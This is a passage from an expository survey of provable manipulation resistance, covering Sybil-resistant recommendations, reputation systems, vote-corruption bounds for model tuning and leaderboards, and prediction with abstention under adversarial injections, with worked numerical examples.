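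Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad items Alice receives is at most of order D log F. F is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users who together voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60%. In real systems D tends to be small because a few people cast a great many votes. No algorithm can improve on this order in the same setting.

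Increasing the number of fake accounts from 10,000 to 10 billion multiplies log F by only 2.5. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because the loss still grows without limit, though very slowly. Alice needs enough time to recover from her early losses. With D = 5, F = 10 billion and a constant of 1, the bound is about 115 bad items. Someone who reads 20 stories a day would see that many in six days. A customer who makes only 20 purchases gets no guarantee.

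Yu and colleagues tested the system on a year of data from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. They allowed up to 10 billion fake voters per story, compared with an average of 1,239 honest ones. About 12% of recommendations were bad under the attack. This fell to about 6% if Alice had used the system for a day before the attack began, and 4% if she had used it for a month.

Once an item has too many votes, DSybil can keep F from growing further by requiring each voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so maintaining 10 billion accounts would take a million computers.

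Most of the harm falls on new users, because they receive the bad recommendations while the system learns whom to trust. The harm is also greater for people with unusual tastes. If no small group of honest users votes for the things Alice likes, D is large for her, and the bound rises in proportion.

### Sharing the cost of each manipulator

In other systems the risk comes from the person Alice deals with, not from bad advice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) considers users who can do each other favours. A favour costs Alice 1 and gives Bob a benefit of 1 + ε on average, but the actual benefit is either 0 or a larger amount ρ. If Bob reports that he got nothing, he may be lying, Alice may have cheated him, or the favour may have failed by chance.

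Christiano's system decides whether each proposed interaction should go ahead, using an early version of the accept-or-decline algorithm described above. After k rounds per user, the average honest user has a payoff of at least about

$$(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon k \;-\; \frac{\rho\,k^{2/3}}{1-\beta}$$

ignoring the constant in the second term. The first term is what honest users would earn if they knew one another and did favours only within the group. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 2, the formula guarantees them a gain after about 120 rounds per user if manipulators are 10% of accounts, and after about 4,100 if they are half.

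The system also has to keep track of who owes whom. If it uses an ordinary currency, even honest users can run out of money. Say Alice and Bob start with one unit of money each, and Alice does Bob a series of favours that each cost her 0.1 and give him 0.15. To share the benefit equally, Bob has to pay her 0.125 each time, so after eight favours he has no money left and the favours stop. Manipulators could also cause shortages by hoarding money.

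Christiano's solution equalises each person's payoff plus the change in the logarithm of their wealth. Payments then count for more as Bob gets poorer, and he never runs out. After ten favours he still has 0.15 units. But from the third favour on, the system counts the exchange as a small loss for both of them, so if Bob never returns a favour, it gradually learns to decline such exchanges.

The earlier accept-or-decline bounds imply that each additional manipulator adds at most order ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' total loss over k interactions, and that no protocol can reduce this below order ρk^(1/2). For k = 20 and ρ = 1, these bounds are about 7.4 and 4.5, ignoring constants.

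Honest users share this loss, whereas with DSybil each user bears a separate one. Sharing keeps each user's loss small while manipulators are few, but 10 billion fake accounts would make Christiano's bound per honest user about 10,000 times larger than 10,000 fake accounts would. But his bound covers every group of honest users and doesn't require a few of them to vote on most of the good items. However, the system only filters interactions that users propose, and the bound doesn't count it as a loss if Alice accepts a mediocre deal and misses a better one.

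### Training decided by majority votes

An operator can also give all votes equal weight and calculate how many false ones it would take to change the result. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method of adjusting a language model after its main training. In each round, the system makes a changed version of the model and compares it with an earlier one, for example by collecting votes from users. Later rounds depend only on which version won, so a manipulator can influence training only by changing the winner.

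How many votes would that take? If honest users are evenly split, the number who vote for the new version has a standard deviation of √s/2. An attacker who can alter m votes can change the winner only if the count is within about m votes of a tie, which happens with a probability of about 1.6m/√s. Over b rounds the probability of any change is at most b times this. To have a good chance of changing the final model, the attacker therefore needs to control on the order of √s/b votes in every round. (The printed theorem has half this constant, which fits an attacker who always pushes in the same direction.)

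With a million votes per round and ten rounds, three false votes in each round have at most about a 5% chance of changing the outcome. But the experiments used a few hundred model evaluations, and over 200 rounds the bound for even one false vote per round is 32%. The bound also gives no protection against a fixed share of manipulators. One percent of a million votes is 10,000, far more than √s, and the gap widens as more people vote.

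The bound is pessimistic because it allows honest users to be evenly split in every round. If 51% of them prefer the better version, that version leads by 20,000 votes in a million, and the attacker has to flip more than 10,000 votes to make it lose. Close votes are much easier to change but matter less. The method slows learning for everyone who uses the model, since each round provides only one bit of information.

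### Betting on a leaderboard claim

When votes arrive one at a time and anyone can watch the ranking change, an attacker can wait for a close contest and then send many false votes at once. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many false votes a claim like "model A is better than model B" can withstand.

Their argument imagines a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on A before every vote. For example, the gambler's wealth might grow by 10% when A wins and shrink by 10% when B wins. If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, these bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result, then gives at most a 5% chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence for A. This limit covers the whole sequence of votes, so it holds even if an attacker or reader chooses when to look.

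A forged vote can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.1. If the wealth K is still at least 20 after dividing it by 1.1 a total of B times, the claim withstands B forged votes, so

$$B=\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(0.05\,K)}{\ln 1.1} \right\rfloor$$

If A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, K is 1.1^600 × 0.9^400, or about 3.4 million, and B is 126. A leads by 200 votes, but part of that lead could be due to chance.

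This calculation isn't valid if the attacker can see genuine votes and then change them. Turning a loss for A into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with one of 1.1, so it multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.22. Dividing by 1.22 instead of 1.1 for each altered vote restores the guarantee, but the claim then withstands only 60 of them.

Small bets withstand more forged votes in the long run but need more votes to get started, so Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes. If A wins a ½ + δ share of the votes, each new vote eventually adds nearly 2δ to the number of forged votes the claim can withstand. They prove that no valid method can do much better when votes are independent and there are no ties.

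On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the order of clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes, while a few hundred rigged votes in the same data could make standard confidence intervals support a false order. But when the method had to cover every pair of models at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on five other benchmarks it could not certify the order of the top two models.

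Much of the disadvantage therefore falls on the better of two similar models, because its lead can't be certified. Readers also lose information about the comparisons they may care about most. In the marketplace, a merchant only slightly better than a rival would have the same problem.

The tolerance is a number of votes, not accounts, so 100 accounts are enough to cast 2,000 forged votes if each can vote 20 times. The calculation doesn't estimate how many votes are false, so someone has to judge whether a tolerance of 2,000 is safe.

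### Declining to answer

Abstention suits systems that can leave a decision to a person or a cautious default. Goel and colleagues introduced a model of it in 2023, in which each round has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a case of its own. If it doesn't, the case is a random draw from the ordinary population.
2. The system sees the case but not where it came from.
3. The system predicts one of two answers or abstains.
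4. The system learns the correct answer.

A wrong prediction counts as a mistake in any round, but an abstention counts against the system only if the case was ordinary. The adversary may inject any number of cases, but the correct answers must all follow one fixed rule from a known class.

Suppose the marketplace predicts whether orders will be late, and orders above some unknown price always are. An adversary can keep asking about an order priced halfway between the most expensive order known to be on time and the least expensive one known to be late. A system that has to answer could be wrong every time.

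If the system abstains in this gap instead, it never makes a mistake, and each injected order there only narrows the gap. The t-th ordinary order has at most a 2/t chance of falling in the gap, so ordinary orders rarely land there after a while. Over 20 million rounds, this adds up to at most about 35 unnecessary abstentions on average.

For other rules, a system that abstains whenever it is unsure is almost useless. If one merchant in a long list is fraudulent, every merchant the system hasn't seen could be that one. Guessing that each is honest works better, since it leads to at most one mistake. A general method therefore has to decide when to guess and when to abstain.

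*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how much the remaining possible rules disagree. For each case, the system calculates what this measure would be after each of the two answers. If the measure would stay high either way, the system abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave the measure higher. Each wrong prediction lowers the measure by at least a quarter, so the system can't make many mistakes.

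When the system knows the distribution of ordinary cases, the formula gives at most 584 mistakes and an average of no more than two abstentions on ordinary cases over 20 million rounds, for a class with a VC dimension of 10.

Without that knowledge, the system has to trade mistakes against abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Over T rounds, for any γ between 0 and 1/3, it makes at most order T^(3γ) mistakes and abstains on at most order d²T^(1−γ) ordinary cases, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, 20 million rounds and constants taken as 1, the bound on abstentions is larger than the number of rounds. Later that year, Blanchard and colleagues improved the bounds to order T^γ mistakes and dT^(1−γ) abstentions, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and proved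 that no method can do better in general, apart from constants.

For d = 10 and 20 million rounds, again with constants taken as 1, the operator could choose between these bounds:

| Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary cases | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 3.0 million | 15% |
| 4,500 | 45,000 | 0.22% |
| 14,000 | 14,000 | 0.07% |
| 300,000 | 670 | 0.003% |

The results in the table assume that the adversary chooses all its injections in advance. Real manipulators can adapt, and Blanchard and colleagues have comparable bounds against adaptive adversaries only for certain classes. One such class consists of rules that compare a weighted sum of p features with a threshold, but its bounds include a factor of p⁵ log⁵ T. With two or more features, this factor exceeds 20 million, so the bounds give no guarantee for the marketplace. It is unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension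 allows useful bounds against adaptive adversaries.

### From corrupted rounds to manipulators

In this model, corruption applies to rounds, and users have no accounts. A manipulator therefore gains no special advantage by opening more accounts, but injecting extra rounds increases T and loosens the bounds. For example, if manipulators inject three rounds for every ordinary one, T quadruples and the balanced bound of order √(dT) doubles.

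A more important difference is that nobody can lie about the outcome. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take, then finds out for certain. A marketplace that relies on customers' reports has no such check. If the true cutoff price is 50 and a manipulator reports that an order at 90 arrived on time, the system eliminates the correct rule. It then confidently predicts that orders between 50 and 90 will be on time, instead of abstaining.

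The results do apply to systems that can verify outcomes themselves, such as a marketplace with its own delivery records. Manipulators can still choose misleading cases, much as sincere voters can distort a leaderboard by asking only certain kinds of question. Abstention limits the damage from such choices, and the system doesn't need to identify who made them. Blanchard and colleagues showed that nearly the same guarantees hold even if the system learns the outcome only when it makes a prediction.

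Abstention means that honest users with ordinary requests sometimes get no answer. Waiting for a human reviewer may be a minor inconvenience, but an automatic refusal may be as harmful as a wrong prediction. The bound limits only the total number of abstentions, because the model treats all ordinary cases as draws from one population. If users' needs differ, the 14,000 abstentions in the balanced case could all fall on about 700 people with unusual needs, who would then get no answer for any of their 20 purchases.
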